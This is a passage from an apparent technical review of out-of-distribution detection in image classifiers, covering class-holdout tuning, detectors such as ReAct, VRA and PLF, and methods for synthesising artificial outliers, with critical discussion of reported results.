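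The result on noise also depended on which classes were grouped together. Over five random groupings, the FPR95 on uniform noise averaged 47.7% with a standard deviation of 47.2 points, so the networks detected nearly all the noise under some groupings and almost none under others. On shrunken Tiny ImageNet images, the average was 29.8% and the standard deviation only 5.1 points. Training on held-out photographs evidently did not teach the networks to detect noise consistently.

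Vyas and colleagues also tried grouping the classes by hand. They sorted similar classes into families and spread each family across the five groups, so that a held-out class usually resembled some of the known ones. This raised the FPR95 on iSUN from 23.0% to 40.2%, possibly because the network had to be confident about some members of a family and uncertain about others that looked much the same. If so, stand-ins can be too similar to the training data as well as too different from it.

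The method still needed real OOD data. Vyas and colleagues used iSUN to choose the settings, including the perturbation size. Without the perturbation, the FPR95 on iSUN would have been 53.5%. They also used OOD images after every pass through the training data to decide which version of each network to keep. They list this dependence on an OOD dataset as a problem for future work.

### Drawing new classes at every step

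Each of these five networks is trained with the same held-out classes throughout. Meta-learning, which trains a model on many small tasks so that it handles new ones better, can vary the held-out classes during training. *Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition using Meta-Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method of this kind called PEELER. The paper reserved four CIFAR-10 classes for testing and trained on the other six. At each of 10,000 training steps, PEELER picks two of the six at random as unknown, trains the network to classify the other four, and raises the entropy of its predictions on the two unknown classes. A single network therefore treats each class as known at some steps and unknown at others.

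With a ResNet, PEELER raised the AUROC from 78.9% for an ordinary softmax classifier to 84.0%. Most of the gain came from classifying images by their distance to a learned centre for each class, and the penalty on held-out classes added only 0.9 points. The penalty added 1.6 points with a smaller network, and about three points when each known class had only one or five labelled examples. These gains are small, even though the test favours class holdout by drawing its unknown classes from the same dataset as the held-out ones.

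Other researchers have adapted the idea to different data:

- *An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR* (2023) redraws known and unknown classes for recognising targets in radar images.
- *Meta-learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Density Estimation in Latent Space* (2022) draws them from many labelled tasks, so that the detector can move to a new task whose data have no labels.
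- *ProtoInfoMax* (2021) works on text and takes its outliers from other subject areas, such as sentences about films or sport.
- *MADOD* (2024) combines held-out classes with changes of domain, because the deployed detector may meet new classes and an unfamiliar style together.

Holding out training classes can simulate OOD data for radar, text and photographs, but the last two methods need training data already sorted by subject or domain as well as by class.

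### Five detectors and what their parameters do

Held-out classes can also be used only to tune the detector. Tuning fits a few numbers in the detector to these classes, but not the network's weights. Mondal and colleagues' 2026 study of tuning without given OOD data tests this on five detectors that work on an already trained network.

KNN scales feature vectors to unit length and scores an input by the negative of its distance in feature space to the $K$-th nearest training image. Its only parameter is $K$. A larger $K$ makes the score depend less on a few similar images and more on how densely training images surround the input.

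The other methods change the network's internal activations and then compute a score, usually the energy score, from the resulting logits. ReAct caps each activation at a threshold $\tau$, because OOD inputs often produce a few unusually large activations that inflate the logits. ASH sets all but the largest activations to zero, with a percentile $p$ determining how many remain. The version in the study also replaces the remaining activations with a single value that depends on the overall level of activation.

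VRA has three parameters, a lower cut-off $a$, an upper cut-off $b$ and a boost $c$:

$$g_{\text{ReAct}}(z) = \min(z, \tau), \qquad g_{\text{VRA}}(z) = \begin{cases} 0 & z < a \\ z + c & a \le z \le b \\ b & z > b \end{cases}$$

If three activations are 0.1, 0.5 and 3.0, ReAct with $\tau = 1$ turns them into 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. VRA with $a = 0.2$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0.3$ turns the same activations into 0, 0.8 and 1.0.

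PLF (piecewise linear function) replaces these fixed shapes with three straight segments. Seven parameters set their positions, heights and slopes. The last slope can be negative, so a very large activation may count for less than a moderately large one. ReAct is a special case of PLF in which the line rises with a slope of 1 and then goes flat.

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive PLF from an objective that rewards separating ID from OOD features and discarding information irrelevant to that separation. The best shape depends on how the OOD features are distributed. According to *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting*, assuming normal distributions for both ID and OOD features leads to a shape similar to ReAct's, while assuming a heavier-tailed Laplace distribution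 for the OOD features leads to one similar to VRA's. Choosing ReAct or VRA therefore implies an assumption about outliers. PLF can approximate several such shapes, so that assumption depends more on the tuning set.

*Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) shows how to derive a feature-shaping function without tuning on outliers. It divides the range of activations into intervals, gives each its own constant, and chooses the constants to maximise the expected gap between the top logits of ID and OOD data. A modified version of this optimisation problem needs no OOD data and has a closed-form solution.

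### Tuning on held-out classes

The procedure that Mondal and colleagues propose, later named SHOT (simulated hold-out tuning), has five steps:

1. Choose a holdout size $M$. Remove $M$ classes at random and train a new network on the rest. Do this $N$ times with different random choices.
2. For each network, draw a tuning set with equal numbers of images from the known and the removed classes. Draw it afresh $S$ times, so that the result depends less on particular images.
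3. Find the detector parameters $\phi$ that work best on average over all the networks and tuning sets.
4. Repeat this for other values of $M$, compare the winners on newly drawn tuning sets, and keep the parameters with the lowest loss.
5. Apply these parameters to the original network, which trained on every class.

With the AUROC as the measure of success, the loss for a given $M$ is

$$\ell(\phi \mid M) = -\frac{1}{NS}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{S} \text{AUROC}\bigl(\phi;\, f_i,\, \mathcal{T}_{ij}\bigr)$$

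where $f_i$ is the $i$-th network and $\mathcal{T}_{ij}$ its $j$-th tuning set. Averaging matters because a setting that suits only one choice of removed classes gets a poor average. To find the minimum, Mondal and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the losses measured so far and uses it to decide which parameters to try next. Trying new parameters does not require retraining any network.

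The last step relies on the original network behaving like the ones used for tuning. Its activations may have a different range because it has learned to recognise more classes. VRA and PLF define their cut-offs as quantiles of the ID activations, so a cut-off at the 80th percentile can adjust to the new range, but the heights and slopes do not adjust in this way.

For CIFAR-10, Mondal and colleagues held out one to five classes, with ten random choices for each number of classes, and so trained 50 networks. They trained 80 networks for CIFAR-100 and 30 of each type of network for ImageNet-1K. The builder can discard all of these networks after tuning, so the deployed detector runs only one network, unlike the ensemble of Vyas and colleagues.

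The holdout size $M$ made little difference on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset, where PLF's average AUROC ranged from 87.1% to 88.0%. The selection rule picked the size with the lowest average. On ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, the averages ranged from 85.1% to 87.3%, and the rule picked a size that gave 86.4%. A low loss on held-out classes therefore does not reliably indicate which holdout size will work best on real outliers, although a wrong choice lowered average AUROC by at most about two points.

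### How much the choice of stand-ins matters

Mondal and colleagues compare held-out classes with two other stand-ins, Gaussian noise images and adversarial images. Averaging their results over all the OOD datasets gives these AUROCs, where the number after each detector is its number of parameters:

| Detector | CIFAR-100: noise | CIFAR-100: adversarial | CIFAR-100: held-out | ImageNet-1K: noise | ImageNet-1K: adversarial | ImageNet-1K: held-out |
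|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (1) | 76.8% | 79.2% | 80.7% | 87.2% | 85.0% | 86.6% |
| ASH (1) | 79.1% | 79.2% | 79.0% | 87.6% | 88.6% | 88.4% |
| KNN (1) | 81.5% | 81.5% | 81.6% | 71.4% | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| VRA (3) | 68.7% | 79.1% | 80.8% | 82.3% | 83.2% | 85.2% |
| PLF (7) | 67.6% | 80.1% | 80.9% | 84.5% | 84.2% | 86.4% |

The ImageNet-1K figures are for a ResNet-50. Held-out classes give the best average for VRA and PLF in both cases. The largest gains are over tuning on noise for CIFAR-100, where PLF improves by 13 points. Against MNIST digits alone, PLF's AUROC is 51.75% when tuned on noise, barely better than guessing, and 78.71% when tuned on held-out classes. PLF has seven parameters, so it can fit noise closely in ways that don't carry over to digits.

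Adversarial images come closer to matching held-out classes. When tuned on them, PLF comes within a point of its held-out result on CIFAR-100, and tuning takes much less compute because the builder doesn't have to train any extra networks. The gap is larger on ImageNet-200, where PLF averages 80.3% with adversarial tuning and 87.1% with held-out classes.

The comparison may also understate how useful noise can be. Mondal and colleagues choose the noise level with the same kind of rule they use for the holdout size, and they test each candidate level on noise of that same level. The rule therefore tends to favour the noise that is easiest to recognise, which may not be the noise that best prepares the detector for real outliers. Adversarial changes have the same problem.

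The choice of stand-ins for OOD data usually matters less for detectors with one parameter, because a single parameter leaves little room for overfitting and often many values of it work about equally well. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tuned its detector's one parameter on synthetic outliers derived from ID data and got nearly the same value as with several real OOD datasets. The choice can still matter, though, as tuning KNN on noise lowered its performance on ImageNet-1K by 11 points.

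The choice of simulated OOD data for tuning also affects which detector looks best. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and MNIST as the OOD data, ASH ranks second of the five detectors when tuned on noise, first when tuned on adversarial examples and last when tuned on held-out classes. PLF ranks last, third and second under the same three conditions. A published ranking may therefore depend as much on the tuning data as on the detectors.

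Mondal and colleagues count wins, which makes some of these differences look more decisive than they are. Tuning on held-out classes works best for KNN on all six CIFAR-10 test sets, but by less than 0.1 points each time, well within the variation between runs. They also write that held-out tuning gives PLF the best AUROC on all five ImageNet-1K test sets with a ResNet-50, but their table shows this for only three. Noise tuning does better on the other two, by 0.1 points on OpenImage-O and by five points on Textures (95.36% against 90.28%).

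Choosing a detector that is easy to tune does not avoid the problem, because the choice is itself a tuning decision. KNN has the highest held-out average in the table on CIFAR-100 and the lowest on ImageNet-1K, and the reverse is true of ASH. The choice of detector matters more here than setting PLF's seven parameters with adversarial images or held-out classes.

### Compared with real outliers

Researchers still commonly tune on real OOD data. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), for example, uses a curated OOD validation set that shares no classes with the test data. Mondal and colleagues compare their method with the tuning sets supplied by the OpenOOD benchmark, and conclude that held-out classes cause no appreciable loss. On ImageNet-1K, the AUROCs are:

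| Detector | Near-OOD, real tuning set | Near-OOD, held-out | Far-OOD, real tuning set | Far-OOD, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 77.38% | 77.44% | 93.67% | 92.64% |
| ASH | 78.17% | 78.22% | 95.74% | 95.26% |
| KNN | 71.10% | 71.48% | 90.18% | 89.93% |
| VRA | 77.75% | 75.29% | 94.89% | 91.85% |
| PLF | 76.82% | 78.08% | 95.27% | 91.90% |

Held-out classes do slightly better on near-OOD data for every detector except VRA, and worse on far-OOD data for all five. The results are similar on ImageNet-200, where held-out classes do better on near-OOD data for four detectors and worse on far-OOD data for every detector.

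PLF's far-OOD loss of 3.4 points is hard to call negligible, since the share of pairs that the detector ranks wrongly rises from 4.7% to 8.1%. The real tuning images come from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the three far-OOD test sets, but this overlap can't account for the whole difference. Even if the PLF tuned on real outliers had a perfect AUROC on OpenImage-O, it would still need a higher AUROC than the version tuned on held-out classes on the other two sets to reach its three-set average.

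On CIFAR-10, PLF does better when tuned with real outliers than with held-out classes, on both near-OOD data (89.7% against 86.8%) and far-OOD data (92.7% against 90.6%). ASH does better with held-out classes, by more than two points on each. On CIFAR-100, the two kinds of tuning give about equal results for most detectors.

Tuning on real outliers can also give poor results. The study of radio transmitters tested SHOT on recordings from four base stations, made on two days. The classifier learned to recognise three of the stations, and the fourth served as the unknown transmitter. Tuning PLF on the unknown station's recordings from the second day and testing it on those from the first gave an AUROC of 45.0%, worse than guessing. Tuning on held-out classes gave 93.2%.

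This failure is surprising because the tuning data came from the same transmitter the detector later had to flag. With the days reversed, the two kinds of tuning performed nearly equally well (75.7% with real outliers and 75.8% with held-out classes), and ReAct tuned on held-out classes was at chance. The second day's recordings were evidently hard to tell from the known stations. Tuning on them probably gave PLF little useful guidance, and with seven parameters it could fit accidental differences.

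A few representative outliers were enough to close the gap. In another test, *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* tuned PLF on random samples of the unknown station's recordings from both days:

| Tuning data for PLF | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Held-out classes | 90.2% |
| 0.1% of the unknown station's recordings | 89.6% |
| 1% | 91.8% |
| 30% | 93.5% |

The station contributed about 62,000 short recordings, so 0.1% is about 60 and 1% is about 620. For this detector, holding out classes helped about as much as having between 60 and 620 real examples of the future outlier. That is useful when no real examples are available, but a builder who can collect a few hundred from the right source should probably use them. The experiment included only one unknown transmitter, so these numbers may not hold for others.

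### Do held-out classes reveal the true boundary?

The case for SHOT depends on the conjecture that the held-out classes lie close to the known ones in the network's feature space, since both come from the same collection. A detector that separates the two would then learn part of the boundary between ID data and everything else, and holding out different random classes would cover other parts. A detector that flags the held-out classes should also flag far-OOD inputs, which lie further out.

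The radio study offers some visual support. In its two-dimensional t-SNE plots of the network's features, the held-out classes mostly lie near the edge of the known data, on the side where the unknown station appears. This is weak evidence about a boundary in hundreds of dimensions, because t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods much better than distances or overall shape.

The step from near-OOD to far-OOD is the most doubtful. It holds for a pure distance score: if KNN flags an input at distance 0.5 from the training data in feature space, it must also flag one at 0.9. But an image of an entirely different kind may still be close to the training data in feature space, as with the airplane given to a cat-and-dog classifier, and scores based on logits don't necessarily fall as distance grows.

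The measurements also count against the strong form of the conjecture. Vyas and colleagues trained networks to be uncertain about held-out photographs, yet with some groupings the ensemble accepted nearly all uniform noise, which is about as far from CIFAR-100 as an image can be. Mondal and colleagues tuned only a few parameters and saw no such failure, but the consistent far-OOD losses on ImageNet suggest that the best settings differ for near-OOD and far-OOD data. Their PLF results on Textures, where plain noise was the better tuning set, also suggest this.

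The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that held-out classes are good stand-ins for other classes of the same general kind. Removing cats and trucks from CIFAR-10 simulates a semantic shift, but the held-out photographs were taken and processed in the same way as the rest. They include no sketches, pages of digits or images from a faulty sensor. Liu, Kang and colleagues draw a similar distinction between recognising unseen classes, which usually come from the same dataset, and detecting OOD inputs, which may be noise or altered images of familiar classes. They add that such OOD inputs are often easier to detect than unseen classes, which may be why detectors tuned on held-out classes still do fairly well on them.

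The radio experiment is unusual because each class is one station on one day. For 12 of the 15 possible pairs of held-out classes, the known classes still include both stations, recorded on the other day. The detector then has to treat a familiar transmitter on a different day as unknown, which is closer to non-semantic shift. This may have helped it in the test, where both the transmitter and the conditions could be new, but it could also make it flag known transmitters whenever conditions change.

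### What the method requires

Holding out classes requires labels and enough classes to spare. A classifier that separates healthy scans from diseased ones has only two classes, and removing either leaves only one. With six or ten classes, removing a third changes the task considerably, and a network trained on the rest may learn coarser features than the original. In principle, the builder can hold out any part of the training data that would be unfamiliar to a network trained without it, such as one hospital's scans, but somebody has to identify that part and decide that it should count as OOD.

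The held-out classes also have to be new to the network. A network pretrained on a large, general collection of images has probably already been trained on cats, even if the builder removes every cat from the later training set. The simulated outliers would then be less novel to the network than truly new inputs, and it might respond to the two differently.

The other main drawback is the computation needed for retraining. Mondal and colleagues report that each experiment took about 30 minutes on a workstation. That is plausible for training a small CIFAR network, and at that rate the 50 networks for CIFAR-10 would take about a day, but it is far too short for training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K from scratch. They tested only convolutional networks, and acknowledge that training many variants could require a lot of computation for image segmentation, which labels every pixel, and for large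 language models.

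## Making artificial outliers from in-distribution data

A builder who can't spare any classes to serve as outliers can still make outliers by altering the training data or sampling around it. These methods use only the training set, so their assumption about future outliers lies entirely in the rule for making the artificial ones. Some methods make complete inputs, such as images, which pass through the whole network. Others make only *virtual outliers*, which are points in the feature space just before the logits.

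### Noise, adversarial images and recombined photographs

The simplest artificial outlier is an image of random pixels. It is easy to generate and almost certainly doesn't show a training class, but it is usually too far from the data to be much use in training. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in two dimensions in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*. They trained a small network to separate two clusters of points and to be uncertain about 100 outliers. When the outliers were spread over a square 100 units wide, the network remained confident in large areas around the clusters. When they came from a square 40 units wide, it was confident only at the clusters and uncertain across the rest of the larger square, even though most of that area contained no outliers.

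The smaller square has 6.25 times as many outliers per unit of area. Lee and colleagues expect that enough extra points would make the larger square work too, but the number required grows quickly with dimension. In ten dimensions, matching the density of the smaller region would take about 9,500 times as many points.

They hope that uncertainty learned near the data will spread outwards. It did inside the square, but it can't keep spreading indefinitely in a ReLU network of this kind, because Hein and colleagues' theorem implies that confidence eventually rises again in almost every direction.

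Adversarial images start much closer to the data. The builder moves each pixel of a training image $x$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the classification loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x[-\log p(y \mid x)]\bigr)$$

This perturbation lowers the probability of the correct class $y$, whereas ODIN's raises the top probability. If $\varepsilon$ is small, a perturbed picture of a dog still shows a dog, so treating it as an outlier makes sense only if real outliers disturb the network's activations in a similar way.

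A third approach combines training images. Mixup averages two of them, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one into another. Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VMF-GOS*, argue against using the mixed images as outliers when some classes have very few images. The mixed images keep recognisable parts of ID classes, so their features can overlap with those of the rare classes.

Their reported results support the idea more than this criticism suggests. On an imbalanced version of CIFAR-100, DARL, a method that relies on mixed images, had an average AUROC of 70.4%, compared with 61.0% for the MSP and 72.9% for Outlier Exposure with real outliers. DARL also adjusts the classification loss for class imbalance, so the mixed images may account for only part of its improvement over the MSP.

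### Training a generator to make borderline images

Lee and colleagues wanted outliers close to the data without having to design them by hand, so they modified a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of a generator $G$, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator $D$, which estimates the probability that an image is real. The two train against each other, and the generator normally learns to imitate the training set. The modified objective is

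$$\min_G \max_D \; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{G}\bigl[\text{KL}(\mathcal{U} \,\|\, p(y \mid x))\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{G}[\log(1-D(x))]$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ gives every class the same probability. The KL divergence measures how far the classifier's output is from $\mathcal{U}$, and differs from the Outlier Exposure penalty only by a constant. For the logits 5, 2 and 1 it is 1.30, and it is zero when all the logits are equal.

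The first term therefore favours images about which the classifier is uncertain, and the other two favour images that look real. A generator that meets both goals should produce images at the edge of the ID data. The classifier learns to classify the training images and to be uncertain about the generated ones. Training alternates between the two networks.

When the ID data were two clusters of points, an ordinary GAN generated samples that covered the clusters, while the modified GAN generated samples that surrounded them. However, the classifier in this demonstration had already learned to be uncertain about outliers sampled from the box around the clusters. In a similar test on MNIST, the classifier had trained on noise, and some of the generated images still looked like digits.

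Lee and colleagues also compared generated outliers with real ones from a single other dataset. These are the FPR95 figures for the MSP on LSUN scenes:

| ID data | No outliers | Real outliers | Generated outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.7% | 0.0% (CIFAR-10 images) | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.0% | 89.5% (SVHN images) | 60.9% |

House numbers are too narrow a set of outliers for CIFAR-10, and the generator did much better without any real outliers in training. But Lee and colleagues still used real outliers to tune the penalty weight, batch size and learning rate, taking 1,000 images from each OOD dataset, and they reported the best test result. Their plain CIFAR-10 classifier was also weak, with 80% accuracy and an AUROC on LSUN of only 40.7%, which is worse than chance.

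The advantage disappeared in a 2023 test with a better network. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the same method had an average FPR95 of 55.6% over six OOD datasets, compared with 50.0% for the MSP of an ordinary classifier.

### Outliers that belong to a training class

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran that test in *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources* and blame the result on *mistaken OOD generation*. A generator trained on pictures of horses is likely to produce more horses, and rules for selecting the OOD-like images make mistakes. If a generated horse is used as an outlier, the classifier is trained to be both confident and uncertain about horses.

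This is one side of a trade-off in every method for making outliers. Outliers far from the ID data do little to help the network learn where the ID region ends, and outliers too close to it are ID data with the wrong label.

The formula by Bitterwolf and colleagues for the ideal Outlier Exposure score can be used to estimate the cost of a wrong label. Let $r$ be how much more common an input is among the artificial outliers than in the training data. If its class is unambiguous, an ideally trained classifier with $K$ classes and penalty weight $\lambda$ gives that class the probability

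$$p = \frac{1 + \lambda r/K}{1 + \lambda r}$$

For ten classes and $\lambda = 0.5$, the probability is 0.96 when $r$ is 0.1, 0.70 when $r$ is 1, and 0.25 when $r$ is 10. The damage is therefore worst for ID inputs that are rare in the training set but common among the outliers. A generator designed to sample near the edge of the data is likely to produce such inputs.

Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of this mislabelling by mixing CIFAR-100 images into the real outliers used to train a CIFAR-100 classifier. As the share of these mislabelled images rose from zero to 75%, the FPR95 rose from 35.7% to 64.2%. Some of this increase may come from having fewer true outliers in each training batch.

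Their remedy, ATOL, doesn't try to clean up the generated images. It uses them to build a second, artificial OOD detection task:

1. In the space of random numbers that the generator takes as input, choose one cluster for each training class. Images generated from the clusters are *auxiliary ID* data and carry the cluster's label. Images from the rest of the space are *auxiliary OOD* data.
2. Adjust the generator so that points far apart in this space produce images that are far apart, which should keep the two groups of images from overlapping.
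3. Train the network to classify both the real and the auxiliary ID images, and to be uncertain about the auxiliary OOD images.
4. At the same time, pull the features of each auxiliary ID class towards those of the real class with the same label.

If this works, the auxiliary ID images have the same features as the real ID images, and the auxiliary outliers have different features. The auxiliary outliers must therefore be separate from the real ID data in feature space, whatever they look like.

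The generated images don't have to be realistic. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, a generator with random weights gave an average FPR95 of 20.8%, compared with 14.7% for a trained one. Separating the clusters from the rest of the space matters far more. In the CIFAR-10 ablations, removing the boundary between them raised the FPR95 from 14.5% to 87.6%, while removing the distance-preserving adjustment raised it to 41.1% and removing the feature alignment raised it to 22.3%.

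Zheng and colleagues prove that the auxiliary outliers are reliable if the network separates the data in the auxiliary task almost perfectly and the features align, but they can't guarantee that training will achieve both. If an auxiliary outlier were a photograph of a horse from the training distribution, the network could not separate it from the real horses while meeting the other conditions, because identical images get identical features. ATOL probably works partly because its generated outliers are seldom that realistic. It also relies on some OOD data, since Zheng and colleagues chose its settings by OOD detection performance on validation datasets.

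### Virtual Outlier Synthesis

Realistic images are hard to generate, and the energy score needs only a feature vector. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, therefore make outliers directly in feature space. Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS) repeats these steps during training:

1. Compute the feature vectors of training inputs and keep a buffer of recent ones for each class.
2. Fit a Gaussian distribution to each class $k$, with mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma$.
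3. Sample virtual outliers $v$ from the region where this Gaussian has very low density, $\mathcal{N}(v;\, \mu_k, \Sigma) < \epsilon$.
4. Pass the virtual outliers through the last layer to get their logits, and calculate their energy $E(v)$.
5. Update the network using the ordinary loss plus a penalty that separates the energies of real features and virtual outliers.

With $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, the penalty is

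$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{ID}}\bigl[-\log \sigma(\phi(E(z)))\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{v}\bigl[-\log\bigl(1-\sigma(\phi(E(v)))\bigr)\bigr]$$

The network also learns the function $\phi$, which converts an energy into a logit for "this is ID". For example, if $\phi(E) = -E - 6$, an ID feature with energy −8 gets a logit of 2 and an 88% probability of being ID, so its loss is 0.13. A virtual outlier with energy −5 gets a logit of −1 and a 27% probability of being ID, so its loss is 0.31. Training reduces both losses by widening the energy gap or moving the boundary. Because the buffer follows the changing features, new virtual outliers move with them.

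VOS works for both image classification and object detection, in which a network must locate and classify several objects in one picture. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, a 2025 work that includes the method as a chapter, reports that VOS reduced the FPR95 of object detectors by up to 9.36% compared with the previous best method.

### How far away the unlikely points are

"Far from the data" is a good description of low-likelihood points in two dimensions but a misleading one in a typical feature space. For example, outliers could be drawn from the least likely 0.1% of a standard Gaussian, which has a variance of 1 in every direction.

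| Dimensions | Typical distance from the centre | Least likely 0.1% begins at |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| 512 | 22.6 | 24.8 |

In two dimensions, the outliers are at least three times as far from the centre as a typical point. In 512 dimensions, the outlier boundary is only 10% farther out than a typical point, because nearly all the data lie in a thin shell. The density there is still about $5 \times 10^{22}$ times lower than at the typical distance, so a tiny density doesn't imply a large distance from the centre.

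Outliers are also only slightly farther from individual training points than other ID points are. In 512 dimensions, two random ID points are about 32.0 apart, while an ID point and an outlier at the boundary are about 33.6 apart. If the Gaussian is accurate, 0.1% of ID inputs fall in the outlier region, and VOS trains the network to reject features like theirs.

Distance from the centre also doesn't depend on direction. A randomly sampled outlier at the boundary usually has deviations about 10% too large across all 512 directions, without being unusual in any one of them. A point that is ordinary in 511 directions but ten standard deviations from the mean in the last is about $\sqrt{511+100} = 24.7$ from the centre, so a detector that flagged only the least likely 0.1% would accept it. A real outlier could well look like this if the network has a feature that responds strongly to something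 absent from the training set.

A classifier trained on the sampled outliers may still learn a boundary that detects such a point, because its score need not be the Gaussian density. But the samples include few large deviations in a single direction. "Far from the data" is defined only once a direction or measure is specified, and the methods that followed VOS differ mainly in which one they use.

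### Sampling without a Gaussian

Real features may form curved or uneven clusters, which a Gaussian describes badly. *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023) assumes no particular shape for the distribution and uses distances between neighbouring features instead. Its method, NPOS, selects the training features farthest from their $K$-th nearest neighbours, adds random noise to them, and keeps the noisy points farthest from the training features by the same measure.

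In one dimension with $K = 1$, suppose the training features are 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The most isolated is 1.0, and adding noise of ±0.4 to it gives candidates at 0.6 and 1.4. The nearest training feature is 0.3 away from 0.6 and 0.4 away from 1.4, so the method keeps 1.4.

NPOS can adapt to clusters of any shape, but it assumes that isolated training points mark the edge of the ID region. If they are instead rare ID inputs with few neighbours in a finite sample, their noisy copies are likely to be mislabelled as outliers. *OVOR* (2024), which uses virtual outliers while a network learns new classes over time, notes that NPOS can produce points that lie within the training data. The energies of these points are very far from the target for outliers, so a loss based on that gap could give the most weight to the worst mistakes.

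Zheng and colleagues compared several of these methods with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The table gives averages over six OOD datasets:

| Method | Source of outliers in training | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | None | 50.0% | 91.1% |
| Energy score | None | 33.4% | 91.8% |
| LogitNorm | None | 17.5% | 96.7% |
| Lee and colleagues' GAN | Generated images | 55.6% | 86.5% |
| VOS | Gaussian features | 43.1% | 92.0% |
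| NPOS | Noise around isolated features | 31.6% | 92.8% |
| CSI | Altered training images | 14.8% | 97.3% |
| ATOL | Generated images | 14.3% | 97.1% |

NPOS did better than VOS, but neither was much better than the energy score of an ordinary classifier, which had a lower FPR95 than VOS. LogitNorm, which uses no outliers and trains the classifier with logits scaled to a fixed length, did far better than both. CSI trains the network to distinguish images from strongly altered copies, such as rotated ones, and nearly matched ATOL on CIFAR-10. Zheng and colleagues had more reason to tune ATOL, their own method, carefully than its rivals, so small differences from it mean little. The gap between LogitNorm and the two feature-space methods is stronger evidence because it doesn't involve ATOL.

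### Choosing a direction and a distance

Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, choose the direction explicitly. Their method, GCOS, uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which a class's features vary most. It sets aside those that together account for about 90% of the variance and uses the remaining, low-variance directions to make outliers. Starting from the class mean $\mu$, it moves along such a direction $u$:

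$$v = \mu + \alpha u$$

To choose the distance $\alpha$, GCOS computes the Mahalanobis distances of held-out ID features and places the outlier between their 95th and 99th percentiles. The idea comes from conformal prediction, but it provides no statistical guarantee here because the network keeps changing during training. About 4% of the held-out ID features have distances in the same range, so the outliers differ from ID data mainly in direction.

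For the 512-dimensional Gaussian, the range is about 23.8 to 24.3, slightly closer to the mean than the least likely 0.1% of samples. But if GCOS uses one direction at a time, its outliers are about 24 standard deviations from the mean in that direction and exactly at the mean in the other 511. The method assumes that real outliers differ from ID data in directions in which ID data vary little. This seems plausible for a crack in a metal part, but an unfamiliar dog breed might combine ordinary features in unusual proportions, which would show up in the high-variance directions too.

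Karzanov and Detyniecki tested GCOS mostly on outliers from the same field as the training data. The AUROCs below are all for the energy score:

| ID data | Outliers | No outliers in training | VOS | GCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Digits with colours swapped | 85.6% | 94.7% | 99.5% |
| Ten dog breeds | Five other breeds | 88.4% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| Intact industrial parts | Defective parts | 94.9% | 80.4% | 95.6% |
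| Grades of diabetic eye disease | Other eye diseases | 69.7% | 70.5% | 79.2% |

GCOS averaged 93.5%, compared with 86.2% for VOS and 84.6% for training without outliers. NCIS, which makes outlier images with a diffusion model, averaged 92.0%. On industrial parts, VOS did much worse than training without outliers, so bad virtual outliers can make detection worse. GCOS was barely better than training without outliers there.

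The difference between VOS and GCOS on dogs is too small to be meaningful. All the FPR95 figures for these methods on that task are multiples of 5%, which suggests that the test included only about 20 ID photographs. The paper also compares GCOS with the MSP and other standard scores, but their error rates don't fit the same sample sizes, so those comparisons are less reliable.

VMF-GOS changes the assumption about shape. It scales every feature vector to length 1, so that only direction matters, and models each class with a von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly the equivalent of a Gaussian on a sphere. Each class has a mean direction $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$, which is higher when its features point in more similar directions. If $t$ is the cosine of the angle between a feature vector and $\mu$, then for large $\kappa$ the quantity

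$$\xi = 2\kappa(1-t)$$

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $d-1$ degrees of freedom, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. VMF-GOS samples $\xi$ between two and three standard deviations above its mean, converts it back to a cosine, and picks a random direction around $\mu$ at that angle.

With 513 dimensions, the mean of $\xi$ is 512 and its standard deviation is 32, so outliers have $\xi$ between 576 and 608. If $\kappa$ is 2,560, a typical ID feature has a cosine of 0.900 with its class direction, and the outliers have cosines between 0.881 and 0.888. This shell is as thin as the Gaussian one, and about 2% of ID features should fall inside it.

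Peng and colleagues tried shells at other distances and found that this range worked best on both CIFAR datasets. This supports the idea of a trade-off between outliers that are too close and too far, but they needed results on OOD data to identify the best distance. Someone building a detector with only ID data would have to assume that the same range works for their problem.

They designed VMF-GOS for training sets in which some classes have far fewer images than others, and it makes equal numbers of outliers for every class. With imbalanced CIFAR-10 as the ID data, its average AUROC was 91.7%, below the 92.9% of EAT, a method that trains on real outliers. With imbalanced CIFAR-100, VMF-GOS was ahead:

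| OOD data | EAT (real outliers) | VMF-GOS |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 83.1% | 98.4% |
| LSUN | 81.1% | 89.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 68.3% | 71.7% |
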